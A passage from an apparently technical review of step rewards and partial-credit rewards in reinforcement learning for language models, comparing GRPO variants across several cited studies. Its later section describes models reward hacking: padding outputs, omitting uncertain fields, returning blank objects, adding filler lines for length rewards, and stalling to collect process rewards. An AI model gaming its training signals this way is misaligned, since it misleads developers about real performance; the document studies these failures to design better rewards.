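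If every attempt is wrong, the outcome advantages are 0 and these differences provide the whole update. The trainer adds them after normalizing the outcome rewards, so a small $\lambda$ produces a small update here. In a mixed group, the outcome advantages of a correct and a wrong attempt differ by at least 2. Scores between 0 and 1 can reduce that difference by at most $\lambda$, so correct attempts stay ahead of wrong ones for any $\lambda$ below 2.

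Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight attempts per prompt and then tried the same method without subtracting the mean:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 68.40% | 48.75% | 14.63% | 31.34% |
| Step scores, not centred | 67.78% | 54.00% | 20.15% | 30.77% |
| Step scores, centred among wrong attempts | 74.92% | 59.00% | 22.13% | 35.06% |

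Centring helped on all four benchmarks. Without it, the run with step scores was slightly less accurate than the answer-only run on two of them. Results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, two small sets of competition problems, showed no clear pattern.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the average update. Their argument relies on an identity that holds for all attempts together, but not for the wrong ones alone. Centring only the wrong attempts also makes wrong answers less rewarding, because it lowers their scores and leaves those of correct attempts unchanged. This is probably part of why the method works. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. With four attempts per prompt, subtracting a single mean from every attempt's score gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while centring only the wrong attempts gave 74.1%.

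The results were less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS scored highest on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, but one of the answer-only runs beat it on AMC 2023, 66.0% to 57.0%, and by smaller margins on both AIME tests.

#### Using step scores only in failed groups

VeriGate reverses the usual gate by using the judge's step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the trainer uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the steps, so step scores can't compete with a difference in correctness. If every answer is correct, the trainer makes no update from either correctness or step scores.

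In a failed group, VeriGate gives each step its own advantage. It first adds up the scores from that step to the end of the attempt, then compares this total with all the other totals in the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$. Looking ahead in this way credits a step for leading to good later steps.

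Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total in a group, or multiplying every total by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This rules out some ways of exploiting the judge, but not padding an attempt with extra steps. Suppose a group consists of two wrong attempts, one with two steps that score 0.9 each and the other with six that score 0.5 each. The first step's total is 1.8 in the short attempt and 3.0 in the long one. Its advantage is therefore 0.19 in the short attempt and 1.70 in the long one, even though the judge gave higher scores to the steps in the short attempt.

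Agrawal and colleagues tested the gate by removing the answer-based reward and training on step scores alone. They did the same for a cruder reward that multiplies all the step scores together. Weighting their six mathematics benchmarks equally gives these averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
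| Product of step scores, all groups | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, failed groups only | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, failed groups only | 27.8% |

Restricting step scores to failed groups made a large difference for both rewards. With that restriction, the choice between the two mattered much less. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues added the answer reward to the step scores on every prompt, and increasing the answer reward's weight did not consistently improve results.

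VeriGate's advantage over answer-only training is less secure. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, comes within 1.2 points of VeriGate without using a judge. VeriGate's lead comes entirely from the AMC benchmark, where it answered about ten more questions correctly. Dr. GRPO has the higher average on the other five benchmarks.

The effect of step scores is clearer in an experiment on difficult problems. Agrawal and colleagues trained only on 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after a pass of GRPO. The model trained with VeriGate then scored 35.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% for the model trained with answer-only GRPO. On the selected problems, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero for both models. The step scores seem to have improved the model's general mathematical ability without teaching it to solve the problems it was trained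 on.

#### Making step rewards negative after a wrong answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Their method is called Principle Process Reward (PPR). A judge gives each search step a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the trainer turns it into a reward that depends on the final answer:

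$$r_t=p_t+O-1$$

The model also receives $O$ at the end. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the answer is correct, the step rewards equal the scores and the total is 3.3. If the answer is wrong, the step rewards are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, for a total of −0.7. Better steps reduce the penalty, so wrong attempts can still receive different total rewards, but never more than 0.

This satisfies dominance for any number of steps, because a correct attempt always earns at least 1. But it doesn't cap the reward for correct attempts. A correct answer after five nearly perfect searches earns almost 6, while a correct answer after one such search earns almost 2. The model could earn more reward by searching more than it needs to, but Xu and colleagues report that it settled on one search per question.

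They compared this rule with three others that can give positive step credit after a wrong answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their rule averaged 49.1% exactly correct answers across three question sets, compared with 44.6% when they added all the step scores to the final reward, 43.6% when they rescaled those scores first, and 38.4% when they used the raw scores at each step. Search-R1, an answer-only method, averages 42.9% on the same sets. Compared with that method, using the judge's step scores gave clearly better results under their rule, slightly better results when the scores were added to the final reward, and worse results when the raw scores were used at each step.

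Xu and colleagues used PPO, which trains a second model to predict rewards, so a prompt can still provide a training signal when every attempt at it fails. Their results support the reward formula, but they didn't test whether it restores the training signal that GRPO loses when every attempt in a group gets the same reward.

#### Changing the reward once the model succeeds

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use one reward while a problem is hard and another after the model has become better at it. Before training, a program breaks each problem into sub-questions with answers that can be checked automatically. If fewer than half of eight attempts at the original problem succeed, the model tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt, but not their answers. If there are $m$ sub-questions and the model gets the first $k$ right before its first mistake, the reward is

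$$R=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{m}+\frac{1}{2}\,O\,[k=m]$$

where the bracket is 1 if every sub-answer is right and 0 otherwise. Counting only the unbroken run from the start keeps the model from earning credit for a lucky guess at a later sub-question.

By design, this reward does not satisfy dominance. With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets all of them right but misses the final answer earns 0.5, while one that misses the first sub-question but gets the final answer right earns 0.

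The second stage returns to the original problems and gives wrong answers a reward of 0. If the answer is correct, a judge labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, reduced for the other labels and for length, so a correct answer can receive almost no reward, as in HaPRL.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 problems from DAPO-Math and tested it on science and mathematics questions:

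| Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
| First stage | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| Both stages | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage, which rewards progress before the model succeeds. The gated stage mainly made solutions shorter and less repetitive. With a second collection of problems, the first stage raised accuracy from 53.58% to 62.36%, and the gated stage then raised it to 64.79%.

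The first stage changes the prompts as well as the reward, so some of its benefit may come from showing the model how to break a problem down. Still, the result suggests that dominance isn't always necessary. Exact checks on sub-answers are harder to exploit than a learned judge's scores, and the sub-questions lead directly to the final answer.

### The case for rewarding only the final answer

Many developers would leave out step rewards. The best-known precedent is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It learned to solve difficult mathematics and programming problems with GRPO, using rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. This shows that a model can learn complicated reasoning without step rewards, though the result is now old and doesn't show that step rewards can't help. Fan and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report on the R1 models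 for the danger that a learned reward will lead to reward hacking.

A poor judge can undo the benefit of a careful reward formula. When Xu and colleagues replaced their specially trained judge with three others, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 32.6% and 34.9% on seven question sets, below the 37.6% that Search-R1 averaged with no judge. One of the substitute judges had 235 billion parameters but often failed to return a valid score.

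In the comparisons, training with step rewards also tends to use more resources. Agrawal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as did Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, who note that their efficiency figures don't fully count the computation needed to run the judge. Chen and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter judge to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A small model's improvement may come partly from knowledge transferred from the larger one. Supervised training on the larger model's solutions might achieve the same with less computation, though these studies don't test that.

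If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as the trained model approaches the judge in size, and in several cases it does. VeriGate's lead over GRPO falls from 3.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.6 at 7 billion, and PPR's lead over the best answer-only method falls from 4.8 points at 3 billion to 1.9 at 7 billion. But HaPRL's lead grows with size for one family of models and shrinks for the other, and ReCode gains 3.6 points with a judge the same size as the model it trains.

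Rewarding steps can also make a model's solutions shorter. On a set of programming problems, the model trained with ReCode's gate was more accurate than the answer-only model and wrote 23.4% fewer tokens. An answer-only reward gives short and long correct solutions the same score, so a developer who pays for every token may want a gated reward even if accuracy barely changes.

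## Step rewards when the final answer is only partly correct

A step weight that is safe when answers are either right or wrong can be far too large when answers earn partial credit. Suppose an object has ten leaves, and step credit ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.5. A perfect object with no step credit earns 1, but an object with one wrong leaf and full step credit earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so training favours the object with the mistake.

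### How small the step weight has to be

Let the reward again be $R=O+\lambda P$, where $O$ is now the match score of the final object. With right-or-wrong answers, $\lambda$ times the range of step credit had to be below 1, the gap between a correct answer and a wrong one. Now it has to be below the smallest gap between two different match scores. If the score is the share of $n$ equally weighted leaves that are correct, that gap is $1/n$, so the condition is

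$$\lambda\,(P_{\max}-P_{\min})<\frac{1}{n}$$

With ten leaves and step credit between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ must be below 0.1. For the invoice with 100 lines and 202 leaves, it must be below about 0.005. The match scores in a group will usually differ by much more than that, so step credit will have little influence unless the scores are identical.

The condition also assumes a fixed number of leaves, as when the score measures recall. If the score divides by the union of leaves, each invented leaf changes the denominator. Scores of 1/19 and 1/20 differ by 1/380, so the weight would have to be below 0.0026. Without a limit on the size of the output, the gap can be arbitrarily small, and no positive weight satisfies the condition.

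Graded string similarity causes the same problem. One wrong character in a 500-character description lowers its similarity by 0.002 and the score of a ten-leaf object by 0.0002. Longer strings make these differences even smaller, so no positive $\lambda$ works for every pair.

To avoid choosing a weight, a developer can rank attempts by match score and use step credit only to break ties. This preserves the order under any scoring rule, but it discards the size of the score differences, which seemed useful in the *DocPO* experiments.

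### Multiplying or taking the minimum

Multiplying the step bonus by the match score doesn't solve the problem either. Here are two invented attempts under $R=O(1+\lambda P)$ with $\lambda=0.5$:

| Match score | Step credit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

For $n$ equally weighted leaves, this formula preserves the order only if $\lambda$ is below $1/(n-1)$. The strictest limit comes from comparing a perfect object with one that has a single wrong leaf. With ten leaves, the limit is 0.11, barely higher than the limit for addition.

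Taking the smaller of $O$ and $P$ keeps good steps from raising the reward above the match score, but it can still give a lower reward to the object with the higher match score. An object that scores 0.9 with step credit of 0.4 earns 0.4, while one that scores 0.5 with step credit of 0.6 earns 0.5. The formula has no weight that the developer could reduce to limit this effect.

A strict gate always counts the match score but adds step credit only when the object is perfect. A better object then gets a higher reward for any positive $\lambda$, but the steps toward a partly correct object get no credit beyond the match score.

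### Paying for each increase in the match score

Another approach is to derive the step rewards from the match score itself. Let $M_t$ be the match score of the object after step $t$. The reward for that step is

$$r_t=M_t-M_{t-1}$$

As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate match scores cancel when the step rewards are added up, so the total is $M_T-M_0$. If the empty object scores 0, this total is the final match score, which potential-based shaping would subtract at the end.

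Suppose a model builds the invoice from Acme Ltd one edit at a time. With exact-match leaves and the union of leaves as the denominator, it might earn these rewards:

| Step | Match score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the correct vendor | 1/6 | +1/6 |
| Writes the correct date, 1 March | 2/6 | +1/6 |
| Adds the line for 20 nuts | 4/6 | +2/6 |
| Adds the line for bolts, with 12 instead of 10 | 5/6 | +1/6 |
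| Changes the date to 10 March | 4/6 | −1/6 |
| Adds the line for 5 screws | 4/8 | −1/6 |

The rewards add up to 0.50, the score of the finished invoice. The fifth step subtracts the full reward the model received for the correct date.

The step rewards add up to the final match score, so this scheme can only help if the trainer credits individual steps. If the trainer sums the rewards before GRPO compares the attempts, training is the same as with partial credit for the finished object.

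Crediting each step only with its own reward can also discourage useful work. Suppose the model deletes a badly organized list, which lowers the score by 2/6, and then rewrites it correctly, which raises the score by 4/6. The trainer can instead credit each step with all the rewards from that point on, so the deletion gets +2/6 rather than −2/6. Finding the table on the page has no reward of its own because it leaves the object unchanged, but under this method it can also get credit for the lines the model then writes.

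### When the best policy stays the same

*SAPO* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple reward of this kind to train models that recommend products. Each product has a code of three tokens, which run from a broad category to a specific item. The model writes three blocks of reasoning and then the three tokens. Each correct token earns 1, so these rewards add up to the number of matches, much as they would for an object with three leaves. Correct formatting earns another 0.2.

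The trainer samples 16 attempts and compares the rewards separately at each position in the code. Each token's advantage applies to that token and the corresponding block of reasoning. This pairing is somewhat arbitrary, because the model writes all three blocks before the code. The first block can influence the third token but gets no credit for it.

In mathematics, there may be no partly finished answer to compare with a correct one. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) instead break a reference solution into points, such as intermediate results. A program or a judge model counts how many points an attempt has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count.

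Simply counting the reference points an attempt reaches could penalize a correct solution that takes a different route and skips some of them. The method therefore also counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. Reaching the final answer makes all $n$ points count, so a correct attempt always earns more than a wrong one, which can reach at most $n-1$.

Zheng and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both prove that their rewards have the same optimal policies as an all-or-nothing reward, provided that some policy is always right. That is a demanding condition for recommendation, since nobody can predict every purchase. Suppose a customer's next purchase has these chances, with letters and numbers standing for the three tokens:

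| Product code | Chance of purchase | Expected matches if recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A-1-1 | 40% | 1.2 |
| B-2-2 | 30% | 1.5 |
| B-3-2 | 30% | 1.5 |

A-1-1 is the correct code most often, but recommending either of the other two codes earns more reward, because their first and last tokens are right 60% of the time. *SAPO* acknowledges in its appendix that, when the policy is imperfect, the reward maximizes the sum of the accuracies at each position rather than the chance that the whole code is right.

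In mathematics, limiting the length of attempts can have a similar effect. If the model can't finish a problem within the limit, it earns the most by making as much partial progress as possible. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. They trained one version with that limit and the other with half of it, then tested both with about 16,000 tokens. The version trained with the shorter limit did better. It had almost never finished a problem in training and had learned only from reaching intermediate points, while the version with the longer limit had learned to guess an answer early and stop.

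### Does crediting each step separately help?

The experiments in *SAPO* used Qwen3-1.7B and three categories of Amazon reviews. This table gives the share of test users whose next product was among the model's top ten recommendations:

| Training | Office products | Video games | Industrial and scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.10% | 9.26% | 12.99% |
| Exact match, standard GRPO | 14.90% | 4.27% | 12.07% |
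| Exact match, advantage divided by step length | 15.35% | 9.41% | 13.89% |
| Matches added up, one advantage per attempt | 14.94% | 9.79% | 14.01% |
| Separate reward and advantage for each position | 16.43% | 9.86% | 14.16% |

The full method did best in all three categories on this measure, but much of its lead over standard GRPO seems to have little to do with partial credit. The last three methods all divide each step's advantage by the number of tokens in the step, and that change alone accounts for most of the improvement over standard GRPO for video games and industrial products.

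Adding partial credit as a single total made little further difference. Crediting each position separately then added 1.49 points for office products, but only 0.07 and 0.15 points in the other two categories. The single-total version did slightly better than the full method on a stricter measure, whether the next video game was in the top five.

Three tokens may be too few for separate credit to matter much. Fu and colleagues analyse how the value of separate credit changes with the number of points, $n$. They use the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is its average size relative to its random variation, and assume that the model reaches each point with a fixed probability $p$ once it has reached the earlier ones. With an all-or-nothing reward, this ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. If $p$ is 0.5, going from 10 to 20 points makes the ratio 32 times smaller.

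Partial credit for the whole attempt slows the decline to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under some further assumptions, so the same change reduces the ratio by a factor of only 1.4. With segment credit, the ratio grows with $\sqrt{n}$ if the points are independent, because each segment provides its own evidence, and stays roughly constant if each point depends on the one before.

Fu and colleagues tested this on synthetic word problems with Qwen3-1.7B. They divided each attempt into four segments and had a Gemini model judge which points it had reached. The number of reasoning steps in a problem determines its length:

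| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Increases credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, segment credit did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer. It did much better on the longer ones, and on the longest it was the only version that clearly improved on the answer-only reward. These results broadly fit the theory.

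Both versions of partial credit included a separate reward for the final answer. Without it, segment credit had a success rate of only 6.3% on the longest problems, barely better than no training. Fu and colleagues found that this reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the length limit, even though in theory it should be unnecessary because the optimal policies are the same without it. Dividing by the standard deviation was almost as harmful as removing the reward, with a success rate of 7.1%.

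The advantage was also less consistent on ordinary mathematics problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method scored 45.9% on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for answer-only GRPO. It scored 2.5 points higher on one set of competition problems from 2025 and 2.5 points lower on another.

### When a model can undo its progress

Fu and colleagues assume that progress never falls. This makes sense for a proof, because a lemma remains proven even if the next idea fails. It doesn't suit an object that the model can edit, where an edit can replace a correct date with a wrong one.

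In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly ignore drops in the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. After each step, they calculate the average log-probability of that answer's tokens. A step earns a reward only if this value exceeds the previous highest value, and the reward is the difference between the two. The total reward is therefore the highest value reached minus the starting value.

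Applied to the invoice, this rule would reward the first four steps and give nothing for the last two. The total reward would be 5/6, or 0.83, although the finished invoice scores only 0.50. An attempt that reached 4/6 and stopped would receive 0.67, less than the first attempt, even though its invoice is better.

The rule is meant to stop a model from earning rewards by lowering the probability of the answer and then raising it again. A model could do this if the trainer rewarded increases and ignored decreases. But penalizing decreases also prevents this, and keeps the total reward equal to the final score.

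Ignoring decreases may make sense when the score is a noisy measure of reasoning rather than a measure of the finished object. In experiments with 3-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues compared a reward for new highs in the probability of the answer with a reward for that probability at the end of the reasoning. GRPO cancels the starting value, which is the same for every attempt at a prompt, so the two rewards should differ mainly in whether they use the highest value or the last one. Rewarding the highest value gave an average accuracy of 63.0% on four text benchmarks, compared with 60.5% for the last value. On four benchmarks with images, the averages were 52.1% and 49.8%.

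Both rewards did worse than rewarding only correct answers and formatting, which gave 63.9% and 54.2%. The full method therefore keeps a separate reward for correct answers. It normalizes this reward and the step signal separately, and gives the step signal a weight of 0.01. With eight attempts, the normalized step scores of any two attempts differ by at most 4, so they can change the gap between those attempts by at most 0.04. The normalized gap between a correct and a wrong answer is at least 2, so the correct attempt stays ahead if both are well formatted.

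The full method, which also trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, averaged 65.1% on text and 59.0% with images. Without the imitation, it averaged 64.9% and 53.0%, so the step reward alone did not produce all of the improvement with images. When Wang and colleagues trained separate 3-billion-parameter models for eight tasks, the full method beat answer-only GRPO on all of them, by 2.2 to 11 points. Each comparison used a single run.

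The method calculates a reward for each step but normally adds these rewards up and gives all the reasoning tokens the same advantage. A version that assigned credit to individual steps averaged 64.4% on text, slightly below the 64.9% of the comparable version with a shared advantage, so these experiments provide no evidence that crediting steps individually helps.

### Step scores that compete with the outcome

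Some developers deliberately score the steps by a different standard from the final answer. In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions by writing queries in the database language SQL. The model can run several queries and see their results before submitting a final one.

A final query earns 2 if its result exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, and correct formatting earns 1. An intermediate query earns 0 if it fails or repeats an earlier query. Otherwise it earns 1 plus the fraction of the correct result's values that it returns. This fraction measures only recall, because early queries are supposed to be broad and later ones narrower.

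The trainer spreads the final reward back over the steps with a small discount, and blends each query's score with those of later queries so that an exploratory query gets some credit for what it leads to. It then normalizes the final rewards and the step scores separately across the group. Each intermediate step's advantage is the average of the two normalized values, while the final step's advantage comes only from the final reward. If the trainer simply added the rewards instead, two useful queries could earn 4 and outweigh the 2 for a correct result.

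This satisfies the bound for the final step but not for the earlier ones. Suppose a step in a wrong attempt has a normalized final reward of −1 and a normalized step score of 1.5, so its advantage is 0.25. A step in a correct attempt with values of 1 and −1.5 has an advantage of −0.25. Training would reinforce the step from the wrong attempt and discourage the one from the correct attempt. Dai and colleagues intend this, because they want the model to learn from useful queries in failed attempts and avoid redundant ones in successful attempts.

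With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 81.40 across ten scores on two SQL benchmarks and their variants, compared with 78.15 for GRPO. The best of the other methods averaged 80.07, which is 1.33 points lower. The gains over GRPO were 2.00 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.60 at 30 billion. The method did well here even though it breaks the bound, perhaps because running a query gives fairly reliable evidence of whether it was useful.

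*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) separates the steps from the outcome even more. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to research a question on the web and write a report. The model first writes a JSON plan describing a graph of searches, intermediate summaries and the final report. The plan's reward is 0 if the graph is invalid. Otherwise, it is a weighted sum of scores for how well the graph covers the topic, how relevant and varied its searches are, and how it combines their results.

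The planning reward does not depend on the final report, so a plan that leads to a worse report can receive a higher reward. Hussain and colleagues designed it this way because a poor report could come from a poor plan or from a good plan that the model carried out badly.

In a second stage, they keep the planner fixed and train the model to carry out its plans. The reward combines scores for the intermediate summaries with a score for the report, which depends partly on a judge's five-point grade. If this were a single grade rescaled from 0 to 1, neighbouring grades would differ by 0.25, so the combined weight of the other terms would have to be less than a quarter of the grade's weight to keep a worse report from earning more. If the grade were an average over ten equally important criteria, their combined weight would have to be less than a fortieth of the grade's. Weights that small would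 give the other terms little influence, so the reward probably doesn't satisfy the bound.

The trained model beat comparable open systems by 5.1 to 8.0 points on three benchmarks for long answers. These comparisons are between whole systems, and the model first learned from examples written by GPT-5-mini, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the reward alone. Hussain and colleagues report that in early experiments, a single malformed part of the output reduced the whole reward to 0, which destabilized training. They changed the second-stage reward so that an attempt keeps credit for the parts it completed successfully.

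## Reward hacking under partial credit and step rewards

Every term added to a reward gives the model another way to raise its score without writing a better invoice. A match score can reward padding or blank fields, and a model can earn a format reward with worthless content. Step rewards can keep a model working when it should finish. If another model judges the answers, the model being trained can learn which bad answers the judge accepts.

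### Padding, omissions and blank objects

Suppose an order form lists 20 parts and the customer has ticked five. A model that reads the ticks and names five parts, four of them correctly, gets a recall of 0.80, while a model that names all 20 without reading the ticks gets a recall of 1.

Precision instead rewards leaving out uncertain fields. Suppose a document contains values for all ten fields of an object. The model always reads two of them correctly and has a 70% chance of reading each of the others correctly. Its expected precision is 0.76 if it fills in all ten fields and 1 if it fills in only those two.

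Empty fields create another opportunity for reward hacking. Suppose seven of an object's ten gold fields are null and the score is the share of fields that agree. An object with ten nulls scores 0.7. A model that reads all three real values correctly but invents values for four of the empty fields scores 0.6. If a GRPO group contains one blank object and three such attempts, the blank object gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only correct answer.

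In each case, a different scoring rule removes the incentive:

| Exploit | Original rule | Careful attempt | Exploit | New rule | Careful attempt | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name all 20 parts | Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | Union of named and ticked parts | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Fill in two fields of ten | Precision | 0.76 | 1.00 | Union | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Return ten nulls | Share of fields that agree | 0.60 | 0.70 | Ignore fields that are null in both objects | 0.43 | 0.00 |

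Dividing by the union penalizes padding, but it also penalizes correct information that the annotator missed. F1 is more lenient toward extra items, perhaps too lenient for a weak model. Adding an item raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 0.4 gains by adding any item with more than a 20% chance of being right.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, used F1 to score a model's choice of shots for a film trailer. Choosing every candidate shot would have scored 0.478 on average, compared with 0.657 for the untrained model. Adding shots indiscriminately was therefore a poor strategy for that model, but a much weaker model could have raised its score this way.

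Counting omissions stops the model from answering only the easy fields, but it gives the model no reason not to guess. A developer can discourage guessing by subtracting $c$ points for each wrong value. If a correct value earns 1 and a blank earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A large penalty can push a model that is often wrong back toward returning blank objects.

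Ignoring shared nulls leaves fewer fields in the score, so each one counts for more. In the example, misreading one of the three real values would lower the score by a third, even if the model left every empty field blank. The developer also needs a separate rule for documents in which every field is empty, because the score would otherwise be 0/0.

In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts, using a reward with a gap of this kind. Before answering, the model names the chart type, copies the chart's data into a JSON table and writes out its reasoning. The table's score counts only the headers and cells in the gold table, so extra columns on the right and extra rows at the bottom don't lower the score. A separate reward for staying between 150 and 400 tokens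 limits how much the model could gain from padding, and Sinha and colleagues don't report that their models exploited the gap.

### Format and length rewards

In a small 2026 experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B quickly learned the answer format but became less accurate. The experiment trained the model with GRPO for 100 steps on 100 GSM8K problems. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags. In evaluation, a response counted as accurate if its last number was the correct answer.

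| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% accuracy, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format-only reward, accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 after 20 steps. A wrong answer in the right tags earned as much as a correct one, so the model had no incentive to be accurate, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and the model may have learned to skip its working to reach the tags before the limit.

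The combined reward improved both measures, so a format reward isn't necessarily harmful when the reward also scores content. Each setting had one run and the evaluations used 50 problems, which is too few to say much about the choice of weights. But the collapse under the format-only reward is much too large to be evaluation noise.

Sinha and colleagues describe similar behaviour with a length reward. Before training, some of their small models didn't reliably write out their reasoning. When the reward suddenly favoured longer responses, these models added blank lines or repeated the same step. This usually happened early in training and could cause a permanent collapse.

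To fix this, Sinha and colleagues give half the length reward to a response of at least 100 tokens and all of it to one of more than 150, so the model can lengthen its responses gradually. They give no length reward to a response with more than five newlines in a row. This rule blocks one kind of filler but would not detect a repeated step. They don't compare training with and without these changes, so it isn't clear how much each one helps.

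They also introduced the table reward gradually. Parseable JSON earns half a point, and the required keys for columns and rows earn another half point. By this description, an empty table with the right keys earns 1 of the 3 available points. That may help a model get started, but it is generous once the model has learned the format.

Their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation only when it exceeds 1. This provides some protection against small bonuses, because slight differences in reward don't become large advantages.

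Despite these problems, step rewards seem to have helped. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% on six chart benchmarks when prompted to write the same blocks. Training it with rewards for answers, format and length raised the average to 49.3%. Adding rewards for the chart type and table raised it to 61.1%, and also rewarding reasoning that resembled a reference solution raised it to 65.2%. Unlike the length reward, the rewards for the chart type and table depend on a comparison with known data, so the model can't earn them with filler.

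### Step rewards that keep the model from finishing

Gao and colleagues' model added meaningless steps to its solutions, but taking too many sensible steps can also hurt a model's performance. Zhao and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model can view frames, analyse audio and run editing commands for up to 100 turns before it delivers its work. The four types of task are choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. They trained the model on 716 tasks from 43 films and validated it on 81 tasks from six other films.

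The process reward came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged each turn three times. A turn could earn +1 for useful progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for an error. The outcome reward depended only on what the model delivered. A program scored the choice and order of shots, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the sound and transitions, and the trimming score combined both methods.

The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

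$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

where the process advantage compares the turn's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same turn. In one run, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 throughout all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30. The fall was steep at first, reaching 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

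These are the validation scores, along with the share of attempts that ran out of turns or tokens:

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Trimming | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
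| Decaying process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall average and the other three scores.)

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model averaged 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 under outcome-only training. It kept gathering evidence and often ran out of room before delivering anything. On the shot-choosing tasks it scored 0.482, almost exactly what it would have scored by choosing every shot without looking at any.

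The process reward may have discouraged the model from finishing. Suppose eight attempts reach the same turn. Seven inspect another shot and one writes its answer. The judge's instructions give routine file operations a score of 0. If the judge scores writing the answer as a routine file operation and gives each inspection +1, the attempt that finishes gets a process advantage of −2.47. Half of that goes into the update, so the attempt's outcome advantage must exceed 1.24 to make finishing more likely. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the judge could instead give +1 for an answer that made substantial progress.

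The judge was supposed to penalize repetition only when the model ran exactly the same command with the same result in three consecutive turns. A model could avoid the penalty by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

Decaying the weight prevented most of the damage. The average on the first three task types was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. This lead came entirely from ordering, as choosing and trimming scored slightly lower. The larger gain was in sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293.

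Those tasks took the untrained model 87 turns on average, against 15 to 22 for the others. They also had a more even mix of good and bad turns, with the judge rating 17% positive and 36% negative. An outcome reward gives all these turns the same advantage, so it makes sense that separate step credit would help most on these tasks. Even the fixed weight improved on outcome-only training for them.

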